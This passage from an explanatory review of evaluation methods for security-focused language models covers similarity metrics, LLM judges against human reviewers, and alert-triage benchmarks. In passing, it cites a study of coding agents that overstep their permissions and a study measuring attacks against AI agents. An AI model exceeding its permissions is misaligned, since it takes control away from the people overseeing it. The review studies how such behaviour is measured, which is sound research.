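Two more versions of Qwen3 showed the same pattern. Of the seven models, five had a slightly higher BERTScore when the evidence was false, one had the same score, and only Gemini's fell. The standard errors are around 0.01, so none of these changes means much. By contrast, the judges' scores fell by more than half for every model.

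BERTScore also did not reflect whether the models had evidence. Gemma's judge score rose from 1.77 when it answered from memory to 2.58 when it had the true abstracts, while its BERTScore went from 0.845 to 0.840.

The experiment doesn't measure how much one negation changes the score, because it negated the models' inputs rather than their outputs, and the two sets of conclusions could differ by more than a few added "nots". It does show that the average BERTScore can stay the same while a set of conclusions goes from partly right to mostly wrong. It is unclear how much of the 0.84 comes from medical vocabulary. Comparing each published conclusion with that of a different meta-analysis would be a simple way to find out.

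The same problem arises with security reports. "The attackers did not reach the payment system" and "the attackers reached the payment system" have nearly the same wording but would call for completely different responses from the company.

### Similarity scores for threat actors and attack explanations

The CyLens evaluation includes both accuracy and BERTScore for the same task, which few security papers do. Liu and colleagues asked models to name the group or malware behind a threat and scored the answers by accuracy. They used BERTScore to compare each model's explanation with a reference. For campaigns, they judged each description right or wrong and also measured its similarity to the reference. The table has the results for two general and two security models, all now old, on threats disclosed between 2015 and 2024.

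| Model | Actor, accuracy | Actor, BERTScore | Campaign, accuracy | Campaign, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.3 | 76.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 |
| o1 | 57.4 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Lily-Cyber | 63.6 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| SEvenLLM | 65.9 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 82.2 |

For actors, accuracy and BERTScore put the models in the same order, which is a point in favour of BERTScore. But GPT-4o named the wrong actor more than half the time and SEvenLLM about a third of the time. Their accuracy differed by 18 points, while their BERTScores, 76 for GPT-4o and 81 for SEvenLLM, differed by only five. A reader who saw only the BERTScores would probably think both models were fairly good at attribution.

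In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the correct actor is Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, but o1 calls it an "outside attacker". An explanation that omits the name, which is the answer to the question, could still describe the vulnerability accurately and closely resemble the reference.

For campaigns, the order changes, and the most accurate model, o1, has the second-lowest BERTScore. This is probably because a campaign description can be correct but brief. Liu and colleagues consider "JNDI lookup and remote code fetching" a sufficient description of the Log4Shell attack, although a precise one would explain how the victim's server contacts the attacker's and what it gets back. Such a short answer leaves much of a longer reference unmatched, which lowers recall and F1. Here the accuracy judgement seems closer than BERTScore to what an analyst needs.

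Liu and colleagues say they used the Hugging Face library for BERTScore, but their description of the metric doesn't name the embedding model. Readers therefore can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 0.76 is baseline, meaning the average score for unrelated sentences under that model. The baseline was presumably lower than 0.80, because at 0.80 GPT-4o's explanations would be less like the references than random text.

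Different models also get similar BERTScores. In the CyLens comparison, the six general-purpose models scored between 82.3 and 85.5 for advice on how to mitigate a threat, which leaves little room to separate a good model from a mediocre one. Their accuracy at choosing the right security advisory ranged from 49.5 to 81.3. These are different tasks, though, so the advice may really have been of similar quality.

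*CyberRAG* has the highest similarity scores of the security papers here. The researchers compared five small open-weight models' explanations of web attacks with reference reports they had curated by hand.

| Metric | Range over five models |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.92–0.94 |
| ROUGE | 0.87–0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.84–0.88 |
| Custom factual consistency | 0.94–0.96 |

The BLEU scores are surprisingly high for free text. A text that copied its reference but replaced one word in every 16 to 21 would score between 0.84 and 0.88. Two people describing the same attack independently would hardly ever agree that closely. The outputs and references may have followed a common template, in which case the scores partly measure how well a model fills in that template.

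The models also received the true type of each attack before writing, so the similarity scores do not cover the most harmful error, a fluent explanation of the wrong attack. In a separate test, the best version of the full system correctly identified the type of attack, or the absence of an attack, in 94.92% of cases. About one explanation in 20 would therefore start from a wrong classification.

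### Longer answers and more complete answers

BERTScore can also fall when an answer gets longer, whether or not the additions are useful. The largest CyLens model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 87.3 for describing the impact of known threats, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.0. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower score to wordiness. In their example, both models correctly report that the Lazarus Group stole $620 million from the Ronin Network, a cryptocurrency platform, in March 2022. The larger model adds words such as "notorious" and "audacious" and comments on investor confidence.

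They conclude that larger models tend to be wordy and to get lower similarity scores, although in their own results the larger model had the higher BERTScore for mitigation advice on known threats, 91.2 to 89.2. A lower score for padding is arguably right, since cutting the padding would improve the answer. But BERTScore precision falls in much the same way when the extra text consists of true and useful details that the reference omits.

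Evidence on this comes from disaster relief, where *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) studied situation reports, the regular updates that humanitarian agencies publish during an emergency. Kumar used 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai to list 15 kinds of information they contain, including casualties, access constraints and funding. Language models then wrote reports from social-media posts. Another model marked each kind of information as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and the average was the report's completeness score.

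Kumar also scored the model-written reports against professional ones from the same day or close to it, and correlated the scores with completeness for three disasters: Cyclone Idai (102 model-written reports), Hurricane Irma (48) and Hurricane Maria (43). For BERTScore the correlations were between −0.43 and −0.47, so more complete reports tended to have lower scores. For ROUGE-L no correlation was significant, and the sign varied between disasters.

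Length explains part of the negative correlation between BERTScore and completeness. In the Idai reports, longer texts were more complete (a correlation of 0.53) and had lower BERTScores (−0.45). After Kumar controlled for length, the correlation between BERTScore and completeness shrank from −0.43 to −0.25, so more complete reports still tended to score lower than others of similar length.

The pattern also affects comparisons between systems. Kumar tested four systems, made from two models with two prompts each. For Idai and Irma, ranking the four by average BERTScore exactly reversed their order by completeness. Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result matters because most people use the score to choose a system.

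Completeness here means that a report covers a topic, even if what it says is wrong. In the same three disasters, the model-written reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. The study is therefore evidence that BERTScore can penalize coverage, but it offers little evidence about factual errors. Language models assigned the completeness scores. Kumar checked 100 of the Idai judgements by hand and agreed with 91, but the model that scored Irma and Maria agreed less often on the same sample. A general quality score from an LLM judge was not dependably better than BERTScore, since its correlation with completeness was positive for Idai and negative for Irma and Maria.

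On threat reports, a text-similarity metric may give a model a lower score for listing every affected system when the reference mentions only the main one. Evaluators can check for this by plotting scores against answer length. If the two are closely related, a prompt that asks for shorter answers may raise scores without improving the answers.

### Search queries that resemble the right one

Security teams search their logs with specialised query languages, and language models can write the queries. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* uses BLEU and ROUGE-L to compare generated queries with reference queries. Its proposed system, which gives the model syntax rules, documentation and similar past queries, scored 0.384 on BLEU and 0.731 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.149 and 0.522 for the best model without these materials.

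Word overlap is a poor fit for queries because a small change can alter the result completely, while a large one may have no effect. Suppose the reference query looks for machines that contacted the Tidewrack server:

> SELECT sourceip FROM flows WHERE destinationip = '203.0.113.47' AND destinationport = 443 LAST 7 DAYS

One model writes the reference query with its two conditions in the opposite order. Another copies the reference but changes the address to 203.0.113.74. Splitting the queries at spaces gives these scores.

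| Generated query | What it finds | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the opposite order | The same machines | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Wrong address | Machines that contacted some other server | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Both metrics score the query that would miss the infection higher than the correct one. The correct query's ROUGE-L equals the proposed system's average of 0.73, so that average could describe a set of correct queries or broken ones.

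The researchers also ran the queries on IBM QRadar and Google SecOps, two commercial platforms for searching security logs. With the proposed system, 88% ran without changes, while nearly all the queries from the unaided models needed editing first. These results are much easier to interpret than the BLEU scores, and the two don't always agree. SynRAG, an earlier system partly by the same researchers, had a BLEU of only 0.129, but 85% of its queries ran. The unaided Qwen3 model had a higher BLEU, 0.149, but almost none of its queries would have run as written. The two papers may have used different test queries, so the comparison is rough.

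A query that runs can still be wrong, for example if it searches for the wrong address. In a study of ordinary database queries that the paper cites, 97% of a model's queries were valid but only 91.5% returned the correct result. The best test is to run the generated query and the reference query on the same stored logs and compare the returned records using precision and recall. The test logs need some events that the reference query finds, because if they contain no attack, both queries may return nothing and appear to agree.

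Similarity scores can also mislead when the output is code. Liu and colleagues score generated patches by their similarity to a reference patch, and the scores range from 76 to 91 on known threats. A patch that leaves out one check could look almost identical to the reference but leave the vulnerability open. CyberTeam instead runs each patch through software tests.

### Where a similarity score is useful

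One reason to use BERTScore is that analysts describe the same attack in different words, and a metric that penalizes them for this is misleading. For example, "the malware contacts its control server" and "the implant beacons to its command infrastructure" describe the same behaviour, but BLEU would give them a very low similarity score.

Similarity scores also take little compute. BERTScore needs one pass of a fairly small model over each text, and no expert or LLM judge. With the same model and settings, it should give the same score every time. A developer can run it on thousands of outputs after every change to a prompt. Similarity is good at catching large failures, so a sudden fall in the score may reveal that the system has started to return empty answers, answers in the wrong language or summaries of the wrong report.

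An evaluator who wants to keep using a similarity score can check the critical facts separately. A program can extract addresses, hashes, CVE numbers and dates from both texts and compare them exactly. Comparing group names also requires a list of aliases. In the 24-token example, this check would find that the address in the output is missing from the reference, whatever the average similarity. Comparing lists can't detect negation, so a person or an LLM judge still has to read the sentence.

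An evaluator can also test BERTScore on the task itself before relying on it, using perhaps 100 reference answers and two altered copies of each. One copy is a paraphrase that keeps every fact, and the other keeps the wording but has one wrong fact, such as an address from another report, a different group's name, a changed date or an added "not". The evaluator scores both copies against the reference and calculates the share of pairs in which the paraphrase scores higher. That share should be near 100% for a metric that is sensitive to factual errors. For an insensitive metric it could fall well below 50%, since the copy with the error keeps more of the original wording. It helps to report the share for each kind of error, because a metric might detect a changed name but not a changed digit.

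## Comparisons of automatic scores with human judgement

A comparison with human judgement tests a metric on real outputs, whereas altered copies of reference answers test it on errors that the evaluator invented. Experts judge a sample of the outputs, and an automatic score is good to the extent that it agrees with them. If agreement is high, the evaluator can use the score on thousands of other outputs that the experts don't have time to read.

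### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose an expert and a matching rule each decide whether 100 extracted statements are correct.

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 45 | 5 |
| Rule rejects | 15 | 35 |

Percentage agreement is (45 + 35) / 100 = 80%. Some of this would happen by luck. The rule accepts 50% of the statements and the expert 60%, so two people who accepted statements at random at those rates would agree on 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 50% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the rule covers:

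kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.80 and agreement expected by chance is 0.50, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that agreement with an expert is the same as accuracy with the expert's answers as the reference, so kappa is accuracy corrected for chance. By the usual convention, kappa from 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate", up to 0.8 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect".

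Kappa can be very low even when agreement is high. If an expert flags two cases in 100 and an LLM judge flags two different ones, they agree on 96 cases, but chance agreement is 96.08% and kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports that Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of these violations, which "mechanically" lowers kappa. But when there are only a few disagreements, kappa falls below zero only if the judge and the human never flagged the same case. The low values are therefore a reason to suspect that the judge may be useless at finding rare events, which is the task in alert triage.

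### Rank correlation for graded scores

When experts grade outputs on a scale, the evaluator can check whether the automatic score puts them in the same order. Suppose experts rank five summaries A, B, C, D, E and a metric ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are reversed, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank and is 0.80 in this example. Both range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

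A judge that gave every summary one point more than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares models as judges of answers, therefore uses correlation only as a first filter and then calculates kappa.

### How far experts agree with each other

Experts disagree with one another, which limits how well any automatic score can agree with them. If each expert is right about 90% of statements and their errors are independent, two experts agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A perfect automatic score would agree with either expert on only 90% of statements, but with the majority vote of three such experts on 97%, so a majority vote is a better standard than one expert's judgement.

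An LLM judge's agreement with experts should be reported alongside the experts' agreement with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, humans had a kappa of 0.801 with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which evaluates a system that writes literature surveys, experts had an average kappa of 0.696 with each other and 0.646 with the LLM judge, so the judge agreed with experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between judges and experts from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. These figures show that judges can work well in specialised fields, but none of them comes from threat intelligence.

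### Matching rules against three reviewers

The best evidence on threat reports comes from the GRID extraction project. Huang and colleagues designed an LLM judge that checks one statement at a time. For precision, it checks whether each statement the system returned has direct support in the article or has the same meaning as a reference statement. For recall, it checks whether the system's output captures each reference statement, in one statement or several combined. It has to give evidence for each verdict.

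They chose GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, inspected its verdicts on pilot outputs, and added rules and examples to its instructions. They then froze the instructions and compared the judge with three human reviewers on 378 items.

| Items | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Precision | 154 of 191 (80.6%) |
| Recall | 171 of 187 (91.4%) |
| All | 325 of 378 (86.0%) |

Hakim and Song later ran ten mechanical matching rules on the same items. One required exact matches, three allowed overlapping words, three used embedding similarity at different thresholds, and three used an entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Agreement with the reviewers ranged from 59.8% to 70.6%. Because the sample is small, Hakim and Song treat differences within about five points as noise, so the ten rules are roughly tied. They added the entailment rules to see whether a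 rule sensitive to meaning would do better, but those rules did not.

Agreement of 60 to 70% is poor, since always giving the more common answer would agree with the reviewers at least half the time. Most of the rules' errors were missed matches that the reviewers had accepted. Hakim and Song say the strict rule missed 40.2% of the matches that humans credited, but that figure is probably a share of all 378 items, because the lowest-scoring rule disagreed with the reviewers on exactly 40.2% of them.

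The gap of at least 15 points between the judge and the rules is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The judge reads the article, so unlike a matching rule, it can accept a correct statement that is missing from the reference list. The embedding and entailment models were small and old, and stronger ones might do better. Hakim and Song took the 86% from the GRID paper without rerunning the judge, and describe it as the rate at which reviewers agreed with the judge. If the reviewers saw its verdicts before deciding, some may have accepted plausible verdicts they wouldn't have reached themselves.

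The 86% agreement is also not corrected for chance. Kappa would be 0.72 if the judge and the reviewers each accepted half of the items, but 0.45 if they each accepted 85%.

### How a judge's errors change the scores

A judge that is wrong about one precision item in five can still be useful for comparing systems, depending on where its errors fall. Let p be a system's true precision, a the share of correct statements that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

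measured precision = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a judge accepts 90% of correct statements and 30% of wrong ones, a system with a true precision of 0.80 scores 0.78 and one with 0.50 scores 0.60. The difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the judge accepts wrong statements from one system more often than from the others. If it accepted half of the wrong statements from a third system with a true precision of 0.75, that system would score 0.80 and rank above the one with a true precision of 0.80.

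Biases matter because they make judges more lenient towards some answers than others. Hakim and Song mention earlier research showing that judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. That research also found biases in human evaluators.

Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running all the systems they compared on the same small Qwen model, so no system had the advantage of running on the judge's own model. But they trained their own extractors on data generated by GPT-5.3 Codex, which, like the judge, is an OpenAI model, so the judge may have slightly favoured those extractors' style. Their best system had an average F1 of 68.53%, against 68.66% for its closest rival, CTINexus, and a judge with this error rate can't tell which is better.

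Hakim and Song cite a 2025 study by Laskar and colleagues, who tested eight LLM judges on relations extracted from three biomedical datasets and found accuracy below 50%. The main reason was that the extracted relations followed no standard format, which is also true of several systems that read threat reports. The GRID judge had detailed rules and examples for its own format, which may explain much of the difference, so its 86% may not carry over to another system's output.

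The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), a study of attacks against AI agents, deals with this by having each candidate judge score a random 10% of the results twice. The researchers chose the judge with the highest average kappa against human labels. They set this rule in advance so that they could not pick a judge whose verdicts they liked.

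### Grading security reports with a checklist

Analysts in a security operations centre write reports explaining what an alert was and what to do about it. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, tested whether language models grade these reports as experienced practitioners do. They first built a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners at eight organisations. The interviewees wanted a clear conclusion, prioritised next steps, the effect on the business, and evidence that another analyst could follow, and they cared little about spelling.

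Before the researchers finalised the checklist, one of them and a practitioner independently used it to grade ten real reports. They agreed on whether an item was satisfied just over 60% of the time. The researchers then clarified the wording, but the figure shows how much even two experienced people can disagree when using the same checklist.

The main test used 40 real reports from factories, buildings and IT systems, plus ten written by a language model. Practitioners graded 755 checklist items on a five-point scale, usually with about three people to a report, and their average grade was the standard for judging the automatic scores. Two of the researchers also processed 30 of the reports, so some of the grades probably came from people who had designed the method.

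The simplest automatic method gives a model the report and a checklist item and asks for a score. The researchers' full method, MESSALA, also has a model break each item into specific points to check in that report, following a guideline based on how analysts work. It then combines this detailed assessment with the simple one. The table gives Spearman's rho between the automatic scores and the experts' average, and the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance between them in points.

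| Model | Rho, simple prompt | Rho, MESSALA | Error, simple prompt | Error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

With the two GPT-4.1 models, the simple prompt ranks the items almost as well as the full method, but it scores them too generously, so its scores are further from the experts'. A manager who wants to find the weakest reports could use either. The difference in scores matters if a fixed score triggers an action, as in the researchers' feedback tool, which comments only on items that score three or less.

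Okada and colleagues regard a correlation of about 0.6 as fairly acceptable. They don't report how strongly the experts' scores correlated with each other, so it is hard to say how close 0.66 is to the best possible result. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, so the experiment doesn't test the most important failure, a well-written report that dismisses a real attack.

The researchers also asked three practitioners and a language model to rate the feedback that each method wrote. For accuracy, the practitioners gave the simple prompt 4.00 and MESSALA 3.67, partly because MESSALA dwelt on minor issues. The model rated MESSALA higher, 4.41 to 4.15. The practitioners' difference equals one point from one of the three raters. But on specificity, they rated MESSALA two points higher (4.67 to 2.67), while the model rated it only half a point higher.

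In a further test, the researchers removed reasoning or context from good reports and checked whether the feedback identified the gaps. MESSALA clearly identified 29 of the 44 planted defects and partly identified nine more, while the simple prompt clearly identified 16 and partly identified 15. Because the researchers knew the right answers in advance, the result depends less on an expert's taste.

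### What Microsoft's analysts measure

In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the daily work of Microsoft's threat-intelligence analysts. They object to multiple-choice tests because analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from four options, and to questions about known facts because these reward memory. They also argue that ROUGE and BERTScore reward resemblance over usefulness.

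Their evidence on similarity scores is one pair of summaries of an attack by a Russian group called Water Gamayun.

| Summary | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Analysts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.710 | 0.342 | Sparse, not actionable |
| Long | 0.715 | 0.306 | Preferred, actionable |

The analysts liked the long summary because it added background on the group. ROUGE-L ranks the summaries in the wrong order, and BERTScore gives them nearly the same score. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with the evidence that similarity scores can penalise completeness.

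The benchmark follows three stages of the analysts' work: deciding which articles deserve attention, searching for related material, and drafting a report. Chen and colleagues measure precision and recall where there is a list of right answers, and record processing time and token use. GPT-4o grades free text from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution. The table gives the range over four models, all now old: GPT-4o, o3-mini, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

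| Task | Measure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject an article from its description | Precision | 0.34–0.40 |
| | Recall | 0.91–0.99 |
| Assign a priority from 1 to 5 | Exact match with analysts | 55–60% |
| Extract indicators | Precision | 0.69–0.88 |
| Identify techniques | Precision | 0.18–0.35 |
| | Recall | 0.14–0.23 |
| Describe the attacker | Accuracy grade | 1.5–3.7 |
| Explain the root cause | Accuracy grade | 3.5–4.6 |

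Chen and colleagues read the first result as over-acceptance that may add to analysts' work, but the counts behind it look better. All the recall figures are multiples of 1/99, so the analysts seem to have accepted 99 of the 488 articles. On that basis, GPT-4o accepted 273 articles and missed one that the analysts wanted, which would leave them 215 fewer articles to read. o3-mini accepted 226 and missed nine. It has the higher F1 (0.55 to 0.53), but GPT-4o is the better choice for a team that considers a missed article worse than about five unnecessary ones.

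The indicator results do not include recall, so a model could rank first by returning only the obvious indicators. In the grades for describing attackers, the averages for o3-mini and fine-tuned GPT-4o differ by at most 0.001 on each of the six criteria. Two different models are unlikely to score this closely over 412 articles, so one set of outputs or scores may have been used twice.

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that checks its output against outside databases such as VirusTotal, which collects verdicts on suspicious files and addresses. In the text, they report a gain of 26 percentage points in indicator precision for all models, but the published results show gains of only two to five points.

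The researchers calibrated GPT-4o's grading on about 100 articles. Experts reviewed its verdicts and explained where they disagreed, and the researchers revised the instructions over two rounds until agreement exceeded 95%. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but the final figure probably overstates how well it would do on new articles, since the researchers had adjusted the instructions in response to the experts' objections. The experts were also reviewing the judge's reasoning, not grading the texts blind, which may be why the figure is so much higher than the 60% agreement between Okada and colleagues' two raters.

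### Small samples and one organisation's experts

A sample of a hundred items can show that a judge is roughly reliable, but the margin of error is wide. If a judge agrees with experts on 95 of 100 items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The range is much wider with only a few dozen items. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement to moderate agreement.

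Items from the same report tend to be similar, so Okada and colleagues' 755 items from 50 reports carry less information than 755 independent ones. A difference of 0.01 in correlation between two methods is not meaningful in a sample like that.

Random samples can miss a judge's rare errors. If a judge makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of outputs, such as accepting a report that names the wrong server, a random sample of 100 will contain no example of it 37% of the time. Testing for such mistakes requires planted cases.

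A larger sample does not help if all the experts share the same habits. Microsoft's scoring table gives mobile malware a middling priority of 3 for almost every kind of target, but a phone company would probably rank it higher. A model that matches the Microsoft analysts' priorities has partly learned what matters to Microsoft. Okada and colleagues interviewed people at eight organisations, but the three practitioners who rated the feedback all worked at the researchers' own company.

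Experts also miss details. One of the Microsoft reviewers was impressed that the agent reported a blank administrator password on many hijacked MikroTik routers, a detail the reviewer had not picked up from reading several articles on the attack.

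## Alert-triage experiments on replayed attacks

Experts can disagree about an alert, and in a live queue a wrongly dismissed attack may stay hidden for months, so nobody can count the misses. In a replay experiment, the evaluator stages an attack or plays back recordings of one, so they know which alerts it caused and can measure recall. The evaluator also sets the prevalence of attacks in the test by choosing how many to include.

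### A simulated company under attack

ALERT-BENCH, the triage benchmark from Tsegai and colleagues, uses recorded logs from a simulated company network. Programs simulate employees logging in to their mail and using shared files. Over four days, a scripted attacker scans the company's web server for hidden directories and WordPress weaknesses, then tries to gain administrator rights.

The researchers fed the logs in their original order into Wazuh, an open-source program that raises an alert when a log entry matches one of its rules. An alert counts as an attack if it matches an event that the logs' creators marked as part of the attack, and as benign otherwise. The test sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 are attacks, a prevalence of 18%.

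In ALERT-BENCH, the model receives one alert and a few search tools, and has to decide what to look up before it escalates or dismisses the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a recording of the relevant network traffic along with the alert. ALERT-BENCH is closer to an analyst's job, because much of that job is knowing what to search for.

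### Five methods on one model

Tsegai and colleagues tested five ways of organising an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, now an old model. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches, then decides. ReAct makes up to five, choosing each one after reading the previous result. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine reviews its own decision, and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers its own checking questions.

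The published rates are enough to rebuild the confusion matrices. Direct-Prompt has a recall of 0.596, so it escalated 134 of the 225 attacks and missed 91. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so to score 0.744 it must have had exactly one false positive, since 268 / (268 + 1 + 91) = 0.744. The same method gives the matrices for the other rows.

| System | Attacks escalated (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | F1 | Accuracy | Investigation load | Attacks missed |
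|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 1 | 0.744 | 92.6% | 10.8% | 40.4% |
| ReAct | 109 | 15 | 0.625 | 89.5% | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 3 | 0.622 | 90.0% | 8.5% | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 65 | 0.550 | 85.6% | 14.0% | 51.1% |
| CoVe | 67 | 69 | 0.371 | 81.8% | 10.9% | 70.2% |
| Escalate if any of the five does | 199 | 143 | 0.702 | 86.4% | 27.4% | 11.6% |
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.0% | 0% | 100% |

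Direct-Prompt misses two in five attack alerts even though its accuracy is nearly 93%. CoVe is slightly less accurate than a program that dismisses every alert.

The last column is the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall. Tsegai and colleagues insist on reading it together with investigation load, and the two are tied by arithmetic:

recall = load × precision / prevalence

Recall can't exceed load divided by prevalence, because precision can't exceed 1. Self-Consistency sent 8.5% of alerts to analysts when 18.0% were attacks, so its recall was at most 47%. It had the lowest load, so a manager who chose a system on load alone would have chosen one that missed more than half of the attack alerts.

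The sixth row shows a rule that escalates an alert if at least one of the five methods did. It finds 65 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt but raises 142 more false alarms, and its F1 is lower. On this mix of alerts, it is the better choice for any team that considers a missed attack worse than about 2.2 false alarms.

These figures count alerts, though, and nearly all the attack alerts come from one campaign. Directory scanning accounts for 126 of them and WordPress scanning for 94. The methods missed 40% to 70% of the attack's alerts, but that doesn't mean they missed the same share of attacks. Even CoVe escalated 67 alerts, any of which might have led an analyst to the intruder. Counting campaigns would be no more useful, because every method would have a recall of 1 / 1. A compromise is to count the stages of each attack in which the system escalated at least one alert, and to record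 how early it did so.

### Dismissing an alert because a search found nothing

The benchmark's transcripts of every investigation help to explain the misses. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across the five methods, investigations found no records for 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts.

An empty search result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. The models' habit of dismissing alerts after an empty result is easy to overlook because it was right 937 times and wrong 211 times, an accuracy of 82%. But 82% of all alerts in the sample were benign, so the models would have done equally well by dismissing alerts without searching.

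Asking the model to check its own work did not help either. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while CoVe's corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Before the reviews, Self-Refine had an F1 score of 0.665 and CoVe had 0.669.

### A system with a separate reviewer

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second looks for faults in that verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

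With GPT-4.1 on the same alerts, AIDA escalated 218 attacks and raised 12 false alarms. It had an F1 of 0.958, a false-negative rate of 3.1%, and an investigation load of 18.4%. The higher load is not a weakness, since a perfect system would have a load of 18.0%.

It is less clear that the division of labour produced the gain. The first agent alone found 50 of the 54 attacks in a subset of 300 alerts, as many as the full system. The reviewers cut false alarms from five to one but used over five times as many tokens. The researchers told the first agent that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that for scans the alert itself is often the only evidence. The second instruction suits this test, where almost all the attack alerts come from scans. The researchers also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

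AIDA's results also depend on the underlying model. With Qwen3.5 9B, it found 50 of the 54 attacks with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.952. With Gemma4 31B, it found all 54 with 31 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.777. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, Gemma's errors are equivalent to 31 false alarms and Qwen's to 41, so Gemma does better on this set despite its much lower F1.

### Sorting by rule number or severity

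Any triage benchmark needs a baseline that does no reasoning. On ALERT-BENCH, two Wazuh rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's.

That baseline is unfair, because nobody could have chosen the two rules without seeing the answers. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer one by ranking alerts from the same simulated attack. Sorting the Wazuh alerts by the severity the rule's writer had assigned gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, meaning that an attack alert outranked a benign one 99% of the time. The paper doesn't report F1 for its rankings, because F1 describes a single threshold and every security team has its own.

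Severity alone does poorly elsewhere, averaging 0.72 over eight datasets and scoring close to chance on three of them. A combined score that also uses simple statistics, such as how many different rules fired on one machine within an hour, averaged 0.92 with weights set on the other datasets. On one dataset with 51 attacks among 1,819 alerts, ranking by the combined score put 50 of the attacks in the top tenth, compared with about eight when ranking by severity.

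Uetz and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a language model for triage should show that it beats this kind of ranking by enough to justify the expense. Their program handles 413 alerts a second on one processor thread. AIDA takes 12.7 seconds per alert and costs about $0.11 each, or roughly $10,900 for 100,000 alerts. For now, ALERT-BENCH is better evidence that the five plain methods are weak than that AIDA reasons well, because a system can score highly on it by recognising a web scan.

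### The same error rates at 0.1% prevalence

ALERT-BENCH has a far higher proportion of attacks than most alert queues. The prevalence formula shows what the measured error rates would mean in a queue of 100,000 alerts containing 100 attacks.

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the benchmark | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Attacks escalated (of 100) | 60 | 97 |
| False alarms | 98 | 1,173 |
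| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| F1 at 0.1% prevalence | 0.46 | 0.14 |

AIDA's precision falls from about 0.95 to about 0.08, and Direct-Prompt now has the higher F1. Their F1 ranking switches at a prevalence of about 1.6%. AIDA would find 37 more attacks than Direct-Prompt and raise about 1,075 more false alarms, so it is still the better choice if missing an attack is worse than about 29 false alarms. Many teams would accept that tradeoff, which F1 does not show.

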